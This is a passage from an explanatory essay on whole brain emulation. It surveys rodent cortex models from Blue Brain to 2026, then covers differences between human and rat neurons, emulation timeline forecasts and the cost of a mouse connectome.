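Frégnac's objection matters less for brain emulation than for neuroscience, because an accurate copy of a brain would be a successful emulation even if nobody understood it. The greater problem for the rat route is that Blue Brain's models were not accurate copies. Their wiring was a statistical guess, and a patch of cortex without a body has no behaviour to compare with a rat's.

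The project ended in December 2024, after almost 20 years, without simulating a whole rodent brain at this level of detail. The Open Brain Institute, a nonprofit that started in 2025, offers the project's models and software to other researchers.

### The Human Brain Project

Markram also conceived the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme that the European Union launched in 2013 with plans to spend more than €1 billion. He promoted it as a way to simulate the entire human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow approach and its management, and Markram lost his leading role the following year.

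By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had cost about €600 million and its aims had broadened. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, and improved neuromorphic computers. Its researchers also built coarse models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures, and tested the models in a clinical trial. The project never delivered the simulated human brain, but this isn't strong evidence that emulation is impossible, since it had neither a mammal's connectome nor a plan to get one.

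### The Allen Institute's visual cortex

Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, modelled about 230,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They built two versions with the same wiring, one made entirely of point neurons and one in which about 52,000 neurons at the centre have multiple compartments and the cells around them are point neurons.

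The chance that two neurons connect depends on their types, the distance between them and, for some types, whether they respond most to lines at similar angles. A model of the thalamus turns films into spikes, so the simulated cortex can be shown the same images as a mouse. The team adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the activity resembled recordings from awake mice, then compared how strongly the different cell types fired and how selectively they responded to particular directions of movement.

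The two versions had similar patterns of firing rates. If point neurons give the same result as branching neurons, modellers could emulate a rat brain with point neurons, which need less computation. Similarly, an earlier Allen Institute model of 45,000 neurons in a single layer still matched many measurements after the team drastically simplified its cells, but getting the rules of connectivity right was critical.

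This evidence doesn't settle the matter, though. The team had tuned both versions to match the recordings, so the two versions were likely to agree on firing rates. They might still respond differently to a drug, an injury or an hour of learning.

In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, Chen, Scherr and Maass have since reported that a model of this kind can solve a range of visual tasks and copes well with noise, as real visual cortex does. But many artificial networks can also learn such tasks, so success at them is only weak evidence that the model works as a mouse's cortex does.

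### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced the largest detailed model of a rodent's cortex so far. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues, including several at the Allen Institute, simulated 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model covers the entire mouse cortex in 86 connected regions and has about 13% as many neurons as a whole mouse brain. Its neurons average about 2,900 synapses each, compared with more than 4,000 in the piece of mouse cortex that the MICrONS team mapped.

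The team built it from two Allen Institute databases. One holds the shapes and electrical properties of sampled neurons, and the other records how strongly different parts of the mouse brain connect. The connection data come from injected tracers that reveal bundles of axons, so they show which regions send signals to each other but not which neurons share a synapse.

GeekWire (2025) reports that simulating one second of the cortex's activity took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, told the site that detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. Running 32 times slower than real time is still awkward for studying learning, because at that speed, simulating a month of a mouse's life would take more than two and a half years on nearly all of one of the world's fastest computers.

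Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, but its branches are simplified. The Neulite simulator's own *Publication* page says that the team used "perisomatic" cells, in which only the area around the cell body has active ion channels and the branches conduct signals passively. A synapse's position on a dendrite still affects its influence, but the dendrite can't fire local spikes. The five-compartment neurons used earlier to estimate the computing power needed to simulate a rat brain would be more realistic in this respect if their dendrites had active channels.

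Other simplifications matter more. According to Arkhipov, the model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only crude sensory input. The visualisation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest. SciTechDaily (2025) nevertheless wrote that the digital brain "behaves like a real one". Arkhipov, more cautiously, told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be wrong or unfinished, and described the result as a demonstration of technical feasibility.

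As a demonstration of that kind, it supports the first premise of the rat route. Arkhipov estimates that Fugaku could hold a similar model of a whole macaque brain, which has about 6 billion neurons, 30 times as many as a rat brain.

### Successors in 2026

The most useful successor is a much smaller model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, with about 67,000 neurons, which Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*. It draws on wiring data from electron microscopy, recordings from connected cells, and recordings of many types of neuron in living mice. The Allen Institute's *Differentiable Biorealistic V1 Model Resources* page links to the code and data.

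The main advance is the team's method for setting the synaptic strengths. The simulator is differentiable, which means software can calculate how a small change to any synapse would alter the network's activity. The software can then adjust all the synapses together to bring the activity closer to the recordings, much as engineers train an artificial neural network. Training takes about ten hours on a single graphics chip.

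Ito and colleagues trained the model only on brief responses to drifting stripes. It reproduced typical activity for the different cell types and worked for stripes of new contrasts and for natural scenes. This is a stronger result than matching the training data, because a model that had only memorised the responses to stripes would probably have failed on the scenes.

One control experiment removed the biological limits on how strong different synapses should be. The trained network could still produce realistic activity, but the wiring rules that had emerged in the original network disappeared. Two different circuits had produced the same activity, another example of parameter degeneracy, here in a model of a mammal's cortex. A model can therefore predict activity well and still have the wrong circuit. Measuring the synapses reduces that risk.

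The largest brain model of 2026 is of a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A rat-sized network with as many synapses per neuron would need only about 43 of those nodes. The simulation ran at 24 petaFLOP/s, roughly 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak, which fits the earlier finding that memory and communication limit brain models more than arithmetic does.

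The simulation by Feng and colleagues takes its wiring from MRI scans, which show bundles of axons but not individual synapses. To save memory, the team developed a method that recreates synapses from a repeatable calculation whenever the program needs them, instead of storing them. This is ingenious for a network whose detailed connections are statistical anyway, but it would be of little use for an emulation, which has to store each measured synapse and every change that learning makes to it.

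### What no rodent model yet has

The shares in the table use 200 million neurons for a rat and 70 million for a mouse.

| Model | Neurons (share of whole brain) | Source of the wiring | Cells | Lasting changes to synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM rat-scale, 2007 | 55 million (28%) | Random | Point neurons | Yes |
| Blue Brain, rat, 2015 | 31,000 (0.02%) | Closeness of branches | Multi-compartment | No |
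| Billeh and colleagues, mouse, 2020 | 230,000 (0.3%) | Probabilities by cell type and distance | Two versions | No |
| Blue Brain, rat, 2024 | 4.2 million (2%) | Closeness of branches, plus links between regions | Multi-compartment | Only in a follow-up study |
| Fugaku, mouse, 2025 | 9 million (13%) | Atlas of links between regions | Multi-compartment, passive branches | No |
| Ito and colleagues, mouse, 2026 | 67,000 (0.1%) | Statistics, partly from electron microscopy | Point neurons | Only while fitting the model |

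None of these models comes close to including 90% of an animal's neurons, and none follows the connectome of a particular animal, so none qualifies as even a "minimal brain emulation". The shortage of neurons would be easier to fix than the lack of a connectome. In 2007, the IBM model already had more than a quarter as many neurons as a rat, but neuroscientists learned almost nothing about rats from it.

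None of the six models controls a body either. Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) built a convincing virtual rat by training an artificial neural network to move a simulated body the way real rats had moved in front of cameras. Activity inside the network predicted activity in two movement areas of the real rats' brains better than any feature of the movements did. But the network's units don't correspond to particular neurons, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation, much like the fly controllers that walk without a fly's wiring. Anyone who builds a more realistic rat brain could use the same simulated body, and the recordings would be a demanding test.

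To pass such a test, a model would have to sense the floor, keep its balance and decide where to go, which involves the cerebellum, brainstem and spinal cord as well as the cortex. Nearly all detailed models have covered only the cortex, partly because neuroscientists know its cell types best.

The field also lacks a model and a set of recordings that come from the same animal. Blue Brain and the Allen Institute both combined measurements from many animals, so they could check only whether their models resembled a typical rodent. That would be enough for a species-generic emulation, but it makes errors hard to trace. If a model neuron fires too often, the cause might be a faulty model or a difference between individual animals. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine the structure and activity of one animal's brain exceptionally rare. The largest for rodents by far, MICrONS,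 covers a cubic millimetre, and most of its axons still needed proofreading in January 2025.

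## How a human brain differs from a rat's

The third premise of the rat route is that if researchers solved all of these problems and built a faithful emulation of a rat, their method or the lessons from it would carry over to humans. A human brain is far bigger than a rat's, but more microscopes and chips could in principle handle the difference in size. It may also work differently in some respects, in which case modellers would need new measurements or even new equations.

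### How much bigger

The neuron counts and masses below come from *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) by Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who helped develop the cell-nucleus counting method used to obtain the rat's neuron count. The volumes and synapse counts are the ones used earlier.

| | Rat | Human | Human-to-rat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 200 million | 86 billion | 430 |
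| Neurons in the cortex | 31 million | 16 billion | 516 |
| Brain mass | 1.8 g | 1,509 g | 837 |
| Brain volume | 2,000 mm³ | 1–1.5 million mm³ | 500–750 |
| Synapses | 400 billion | 170 trillion | 425 |

The human neuron counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion is an average from only four brains, all from men. Another group used the same method on five elderly women's brains and got an average of 67 billion. He concludes that the evidence supports anything from 61 to 99 billion, or 305 to 495 times the rat's count. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages run from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons, or 330 to 680 times the rat's. This uncertainty hardly affects whether emulating a human brain is feasible.

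Imaging depends on volume. A brain of 1.5 million cubic millimetres contains 1.5 × 10²¹ voxels of 10 nanometres, so at 200 million voxels per second:

1.5 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 237,000 microscope-years

A thousand of the fastest electron microscopes would need 237 years to image a human brain. The most optimistic estimate for expansion microscopy is 19 microscope-years for a rat brain, which becomes about 14,000 for a human brain. Electron microscopes might be fast enough for a rat, but a human project would need a much faster imaging method, so the one used for the rat would not carry over.

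Tracing also gets harder with volume. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 11 million person-years, compared with 15,000 for a rat's. Longer axons also give software more chances to make an error. A human brain has 750 times the volume of a rat's, which makes it about nine times as long. If software could trace 90% of the axons running the length of a rat's brain without an error, it would trace only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of those running the length of a human's.

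The computing power needed depends mostly on the number of synapses, which nobody has counted across either brain. The ratio of 425 assumes that neurons in both species average about 2,000 synapses. A chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), edited by Striedter, Avise and Ayala, notes that the few available studies suggest a constant density of synapses across species. The number of synapses would then be proportional to brain size, giving a human 837 times as many as a rat, or 335 trillion. That would double the earlier estimate of 40,000 chips for a human emulation. These higher estimates are probably too high, because a larger share of the human brain is white matter, which consists mainly of axons and has few synapses.

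Energy use is a rough indication of how active those synapses are. Herculano-Houzel divided each brain's glucose consumption by its number of neurons and found that the result varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates. The average human neuron uses about 11% less than the average rat neuron. Signalling at synapses accounts for most of this energy, so human neurons probably don't signal much more than rat neurons do. Event-driven software, whose workload depends on the number of spikes, therefore probably wouldn't have to do much more work per neuron to simulate a human brain than a rat's.

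### Rodent and primate brains grow differently

Among rodents, species with more neurons also have larger neurons, so brain mass rises much faster than the number of cells. Among primates the two rise almost together. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, gives these rules for a brain with N neurons:

Rodents: mass ∝ N^1.55

Primates: mass ∝ N^1.06

A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent's brain 35 times heavier and a primate's only 11 times heavier. If a rodent's brain had 86 billion neurons, as a human's does, the rodent scaling rule predicts it would weigh 35 kilograms, almost four times as much as a blue whale's. Scaling up at the same rate from an actual rat brain, which is lighter than the rule predicts, gives about 22 kilograms. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kilograms would have only 12 billion neurons, 2 billion of them in the cortex. The primate rule predicts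 93 billion for that weight, close to the human number.

Goriely warns against basing scaling laws on so few human brains. But even his lowest figure, 61 billion neurons, is five times what the rodent scaling rule predicts, so the basic contrast still holds.

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species from six groups of mammals. In the cortex, neurons followed the same scaling rule in every group except primates. Cells other than neurons followed one rule in all six groups. The researchers inferred the size of neurons from how tightly they were packed, rather than measuring it directly, so the comparison can't show whether the cell bodies, dendrites or axons had grown.

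These differences matter a great deal to someone who hopes to reach human-level ability by enlarging a rat model, but not to someone copying a human brain, since a scan would capture whatever is there. In software, a modeller could add neurons without making them bigger. But the wiring would have to change too, and a modeller could learn little from a rat's brain about how to change it. *In the Light of Evolution* reports that in primates, the number of cortical neurons that send axons into the white matter grows only as N^0.841, where N is the total number of cortical neurons. With ten times as many neurons, the share making these long connections falls by about 31%.

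### Differences between the neurons themselves

Most direct evidence on human neurons comes from small pieces of cortex that surgeons remove while treating epilepsy or tumours. *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites* (Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 pyramidal cells from such tissue with 30 from rats, all from layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex. The human cells averaged 9.1 millimetres of dendrite each, and the rat cells 5.2.

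The team found almost the same delay in 17 connected pairs of human cells (1.11 milliseconds) as in 19 rat pairs (1.13), although longer branches ought to slow signals down. Spikes travelled along the axons at the same speed in both species. In human dendrites, signals from synapses travelled 26% faster towards the cell body than in rat dendrites, and spikes travelled 47% faster away from it. In the team's models, most of the faster travel towards the cell body was due to the large tree of dendrites around it, with a smaller contribution from thicker branches and other electrical properties.

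Comparing humans with mice can exaggerate how much humans differ from rats. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements from one region of the hippocampus, where pyramidal cells average 18.6 millimetres of dendrite in humans, 12.9 in rats and 3.7 in mice. In a neighbouring region, however, the rat's cells (7.5 millimetres) are closer to the mouse's (6.5) than to the human's (12.5).

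Deeper in the cortex, in layer 5, dendrites are more electrically isolated from the cell body in humans than in rats. *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues, 2018) reports direct recordings from both species, in which a signal starting near the surface of the cortex was much weaker when it reached the cell body in a human neuron than in a rat neuron. According to the McGovern Institute's *Electrical properties of dendrites help explain our brain's unique computing power*, human dendrites have the same number of ion channels as rat dendrites, spread over a larger area. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Increased Electrical Compartmentalization Observed in Human Cortical Neurons* adds that voltage fades at a similar rate with distance in both species, so the extra loss comes from the greater length of human dendrites.

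*Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to ten mammals, from a shrew to a human. In nine of them, species with larger neurons have more ion channels in each patch of membrane, which keeps the total capacity for current per cubic millimetre of cortex constant. Humans are the exception, and *One Disorder, Two Brains* puts the human value at about a quarter of what the rule predicts.

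Length alone can change what a dendrite does, even within one animal, so this exception may not explain human intelligence. *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* compared two visual areas of the mouse's cortex. Cells in one area had shorter, less excitable main dendrites and were less likely to fire in bursts. Some differences between rats and people may therefore come from ordinary variation in length that a good model of a rat would already handle.

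Researchers also disagree about how much charge human membranes store. *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* reports a capacitance of about 0.5 microfarads per square centimetre in layers 2 and 3, half the usual value. But Oláh and colleagues found no significant difference between 19 human and 20 rat cells from the same layers, and the 2018 recordings from layer 5 showed none either. Tore and colleagues still list low capacitance among the distinctive features of human cells, with the caveat "if confirmed". Because the direct comparison counts against the lower value, it would be unwise to build that value into a model.

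Human channels and synapses also seem better suited to sustained, rapid signalling. Tore and colleagues describe experiments in which neurons fired 200 spikes at 70 per second. By the end, the voltage in human cells still rose at 75% of its original speed, compared with 56% in rodent cells. After a burst of activity, connections between human pyramidal cells recovered their full strength within half a second, but rodent connections did not.

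One synapse measurement bears directly on the plan to estimate strength from size. At connections from pyramidal cells to a fast-firing type of inhibitory cell, the zone that releases transmitter averages 0.077 square micrometres in humans and 0.041 in rats. Each human zone has about six release sites, compared with 1.6 in a rat:

H: 6 ÷ 0.077 ≈ 78 sites per square micrometre

Rat: 1.6 ÷ 0.041 ≈ 39 sites per square micrometre

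A human synapse of this kind therefore has twice as many release sites as a rat synapse of the same size, so a size-to-strength conversion calibrated on rats could badly underestimate how strong it is.

Most human brain cell types have a recognisable counterpart in rodents, but the counterpart does not always behave the same way. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* matches the giant Betz cells of humans and macaques to a type of mouse neuron, but when given a long, steady input, the primate cells pause early on and then fire much faster. In 2018 researchers described the rosehip cell, an inhibitory human neuron whose combination of active genes they could not find in mouse cortex.

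### New settings or a new model

Many of these findings would only change the numbers in a rat model. For example, halving a membrane's capacitance halves τ, the time constant in the integrate-and-fire equation. The example cell from the section on computing power would then fire after about 16 milliseconds instead of 32, but the equation would be the same.

| Human difference | What a modeller would have to change |
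|---|---|
| Longer, thicker dendrites | The dimensions of each compartment |
| Lower capacitance, if real | One number per cell type |
| Channels that open at different voltages | The settings of the channel equations |
| Faster recovery of synapses | The recovery time in the synapse equation |
| More release sites for a synapse's size | The conversion from size to strength |
| Dendrites that work as separate units | Point neurons, which would need replacing with multi-compartment ones |
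| Cell types with no rodent counterpart | The list of cell types, with new wiring and settings for each |

The two kinds of change are not always clearly distinct. *Modeling Reveals Human–Rodent Differences in H-Current Kinetics* describes an attempt to adapt a rodent model to a human layer 5 neuron. The modellers had to change the maximum strength of many currents and also write a new description of one of them, the h-current, which flows when a cell's voltage drops. Human cells respond more strongly to such drops, yet the human model's maximum h-current was lower than the rodent model's, because more of its channels opened at the relevant voltages. Increasing the maximum strength of the rodent current would have reproduced the stronger response through the wrong mechanism.

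Point neurons cannot represent isolated dendrites, whose branches process their inputs separately. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, note that human dendrites can produce fast calcium spikes of their own. If isolated dendrites affect behaviour, a rat emulation that worked with point neurons would not prove that a human emulation could work with them.

Wiring might differ as well. *Of mice and men* compares 235 human and 38 mouse pyramidal cells and concludes that human dendrites branch more densely near the cell body and are not just enlarged mouse dendrites. Networks built from them also have more large groups of interconnected cells. But the researchers did not trace those networks and instead assumed that a random half of the places where branches touch are synapses. This resembles the closeness rule that failed in Kasthuri's tissue. A scan of human cortex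 would replace the guess with real connections, so it is a problem only for modellers who use statistical wiring instead of a connectome.

### Working with human brains

Some of the best tools for studying rats depend on altering neurons while the animal is alive. *Signature morpho-electric, transcriptomic, and dendritic properties* (2021) explains that researchers know certain layer 5 cells mainly from rodents, in which they can label the cells by injecting tracers or breeding genetically altered animals. They can't do this to a person whose brain they plan to scan. A human project would therefore have to do without protein barcodes and most calcium imaging and optogenetics, unless researchers found a safe way to deliver the genes these methods require to a whole living brain.

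The available tissue is also a poor sample of the brain. Surgeons remove only what a patient's treatment requires, so most human measurements come from a few parts of the cortex. The tissue survives for only a day or two. Illness could distort the results, although *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* reports that the shape of neurons from epilepsy patients was unrelated to the cause, severity or length of their disease. Recordings of single neurons in living people come almost entirely from patients who need electrodes for medical reasons, and doctors would not add more just for modelling. These recordings cover far fewer cells than recordings in mice.

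*Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, September 2026) reports on mice whose cortex researchers grew from human-derived cells. These mice are a partial substitute for human brains in research, because they might let researchers use genetic tools on human neurons in a living brain. The neurons would still receive signals from a mouse's senses and control a mouse's body, so researchers could learn more about human cells than about human circuits.

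Preserving a whole human brain is harder too. Researchers can fix a rat's brain while the animal is still alive, but with a person they would have to wait until after death, when blood may have clotted and tissue has begun to decay. Soaking the brain from outside is too slow, because the deep tissue could decay before the fixative reached it. A cube with the volume of a human brain would be about 114 millimetres on a side, nine times the 12.6 millimetres for a rat's, so chemicals would take about 80 times as long to diffuse to the centre. Cutting the brain into millimetre-thick slabs, as suggested for a rat, would help only with the later stains, and a human brain would need more than 100 slabs.

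Learning may be the largest practical difference. A generic rat emulation could start with connection strengths typical for its age and learn a maze within days or weeks of simulated time. A human emulation built the same way would not know any particular language, because a person's knowledge depends on the strengths of particular synapses, and averaging across people would erase it. The modellers would have to raise the emulation like a child or copy an adult. Raising it would take about 20 years at real-time speed, and the learning rules would have to stay accurate throughout. Copying an adult would require a far more exact scan than a generic rat does, in order to preserve decades of learning.

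### Is the human brain an enlarged version of a common design?

There is a good case that all mammals' brains share one basic plan. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, finds that the types of cortical neuron, their electrical properties and their circuits are remarkably consistent, especially among marsupial and placental mammals. The cortex is over 2,500 micrometres thick in humans and about 1,200 in mice, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* describes its layers as largely the same. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* reports that, whatever the size of the brain, axons and dendrites each fill about a third of the cortex's grey matter, and dendritic spines (the small bumps that receive many synapses) and glia each fill about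 a ninth.

Herculano-Houzel thinks human abilities probably differ from other animals' in degree, and that the number of neurons explains much of the gap. She compares a capuchin monkey with a capybara, a giant rodent. The capybara has the heavier brain (75 grams to 52), but the capuchin has more than twice as many neurons and far more flexible behaviour. On her account, the human brain is an enlarged primate brain and so differs from an enlarged rat brain.

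The location of neurons matters as well as their number. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. An elephant therefore has about 6 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, compared with 17 billion in a human.

*Beyond scaling*, a paper from July 2026, argues instead that brains reorganise as they grow, and treats the unusual human ion channels as evidence. An older example is the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts it at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. But these figures go back to the early anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, and Herculano-Houzel says modern measurements have overturned the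 idea that the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large. *A Brain for Speech* takes the middle position that the prefrontal cortex grows along with other higher-order areas, while basic sensory and movement areas change less.

The evidence that rat and human brains share a common plan is strongest for cells and local circuits, and weakest for how large areas divide the work. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* reports that almost every structure and cell type in a mouse's brain also exists in primates, but that the species differ enough to hamper medical research. A working rat model would therefore be a good starting point for modelling human neurons, but a poor guide to how a human brain is organised as a whole.

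Rats are good navigators, and their hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses at a junction, these cells sometimes fire in an order that matches a route ahead, which many neuroscientists interpret as a simple form of planning. The human hippocampus also has neurons that respond to location. Rats learn from each other, too. A rat that smells a food on another's breath will later prefer that food. But rats have no language, and they don't pass on inventions for later generations to improve.

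Researchers could use a rat emulation to test their models of memory and navigation, but not their models of language. If language needs only more of the kinds of neurons rats have, methods that worked for the rat might be enough. If it depends on some feature of human cells or wiring that rats lack, researchers might not discover that they had left it out until a human emulation failed to learn to talk.

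## Forecasts, costs and timelines

Researchers and futurists have been setting dates for human brain emulation for about 20 years, and some of those dates have passed. In 2008 Markram believed he could model a complete human brain on a single machine within ten years if computing speed kept growing exponentially and energy efficiency improved. He made another ten-year promise in 2009. Computers kept getting faster, but the last large cortex model from his Blue Brain Project had only 2% of a rat's neurons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that simulations built from brain scans would pass for real people by 2029. That date is three years away, and nobody has yet scanned even a mouse's brain in enough detail.

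### Dates from the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful. For each level of biological detail, they estimated how many operations per second a human brain model would need and when $1 million would buy a computer that fast. They used two trends. On the faster one, drawn from supercomputers, processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years. On the slower one, for ordinary computers, it takes 6.4 years. A rat has 0.26% as many synapses as a human, or about 10^−2.6, so computers fast enough for a rat should arrive earlier by:

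2.6 × 3.7 ≈ 9.6 years, or about 16 years on the slower trend

| Level of detail | Human, FLOP/s | Human, faster trend | Human, slower trend | Rat, faster trend | Rat, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 2009 | 2026 |
| 5: ion channels and voltages | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 2023 | 2052 |
| 6: chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 2034 | 2071 |

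The dates cover only processing power, so a laboratory could have a powerful enough computer before it has an emulation to run. A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by 11 years on the faster trend or 19 on the slower. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades before that.

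So far the slower trend has been more accurate. By the roadmap's figures, emulating a rat brain at level 4 takes 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 39 H100s. Renting those for a year costs about $680,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the 2026 date was close, at least for processing speed. Emulating a human brain at level 4 would take about 15,000 H100s, at $260 million a year. On the faster trend, $1 million should have bought enough computing power for the human emulation by 2019.

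### Forecasts from 2014

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether human brain emulation could arrive by 2063. They argued that it would require technology to scan the brain, translate the scan into a model, run the model, and simulate a body and its surroundings. They thought the most likely outcome was that emulation would arrive by then and that people would use it fairly cooperatively. Their biggest technical doubt was whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain, and such probes are still speculative.

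Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put probabilities on the date. In a Monte Carlo model, a program picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with these inputs:

| Input | How the program picks it |
|---|---|
| Biological detail needed | Centred near level 5, with a standard deviation of one level |
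| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random samples of past data |
| Start of serious work on scanning | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
| Time to make scanning work | 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to learn to turn scans into models | Much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

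The level of detail determines the computing power needed, C. If M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys in year t and B is the budget, the hardware is ready in the first year when:

M(t) × B ≥ C

Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three parts is ready:

T = the latest of T(hardware), T(scanning) and T(neuroscience)

For example, level 5 needs 10²² FLOP/s, so with a budget of $100 million, each dollar has to buy 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the speed of about one and a half H100s. Suppose computing reaches that price in 2060. If scanning research starts in 2030 and takes 12 years, and learning to interpret the scans takes 25, those parts are ready in 2042 and 2055, so emulation arrives in 2060, when the computing is ready. Needing all three pushes the date back a lot. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all three were ready would be 12.5%.

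Among the model's successful scenarios, the median date for emulation was 2064, half fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never became good enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 was 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. With a different set of historical computing data, the median was earlier, at 2059, but the share of failures rose to 51%, which leaves a chance of about 25% by 2059. A third version, with no ceiling on computing but slower growth, gave a median of 2115.

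All three versions of the model assume that a brain can run on a computer and that a scan can capture what matters. Sandberg wrote that the model mostly combines his own guesses and that readers should treat it with plenty of caution. It is useful because anyone can change a guess and see how it affects the results.

### How the assumptions held up

Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56% of the main version's successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. For a rat, that order now looks wrong, because a few hundred chips could run a fairly detailed rat-sized model today, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Hardware could still come last if a rat model needs the roadmap's full version of level 5, which no current supercomputer could run.

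Sandberg left memory out of his forecasting model because he expected computers to have enough of it many years before they had enough processing power. He was wrong, because memory now limits large brain models more than processing power does.

He also assumed that once serious work began, scanning a human brain would take about as long as the Human Genome Project. Work on the fruit fly suggests that this was optimistic. The Spanish news site Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026) recounts that when the Janelia Research Campus set out to map the fly's nervous system in 2008, many experts thought the plan close to madness. Janelia's founding director, Gerry Rubin, bet that better imaging and computing would cut the cost, and he was right. But the complete map of the male fly still took almost two decades, and a rat has about 1,200 times as many neurons.

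How much warning people would get before a human emulation depends partly on which requirement is met last. If computing power came last, researchers would emulate a rat years before they could afford the computers for a human. If understanding came last, the computers would already exist, and a method that worked on a small animal might soon work on larger ones. There would still be some delay, because scanning a human brain would take far more microscopes than scanning a rat's.

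### What a mouse connectome would cost

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), the standard plan for mapping a mammal's brain, recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. It estimates that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. According to Schons, the full report put imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading at $7–21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

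Those figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year of proofreading. The earlier calculation of $6 billion for a mouse gave a similar total only because it assumed three times as much work at $10 an hour. The fly provides another check. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* estimates that proofreading the FlyWire map took 33 person-years. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons, so proofreading its map would take 16,500 person-years if its neurons were equally easy to trace. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, so a figure six times as high is plausible.

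Schons argues that a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, the AI system that speeds up proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) gives the savings that E11 Bio, the nonprofit developing the barcodes, expects in steps other than proofreading. The table applies these savings to Wellcome's costs and uses PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain for proofreading.

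| Step, for a mouse | 2023 estimate | Claimed saving | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 10-fold, from light microscopes | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold, from more efficient software | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 84-fold, from PATHFINDER | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $111–360 million |

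The $100 million figure is therefore slightly below the bottom of the range, even if every saving is achieved. Barcodes might reduce proofreading further, but nobody has measured how much they would save beyond what PATHFINDER does. Storage would raise the cost. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress the images as the microscopes produced them. Elsewhere in his essay, Schons puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, which fits the table better.

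The $100 million may not be an independent estimate either. In December 2024, Payne predicted that a mouse connectome could become 100 times cheaper within five years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds Wellcome's estimate to $10 billion, and a hundredth of that is $100 million.

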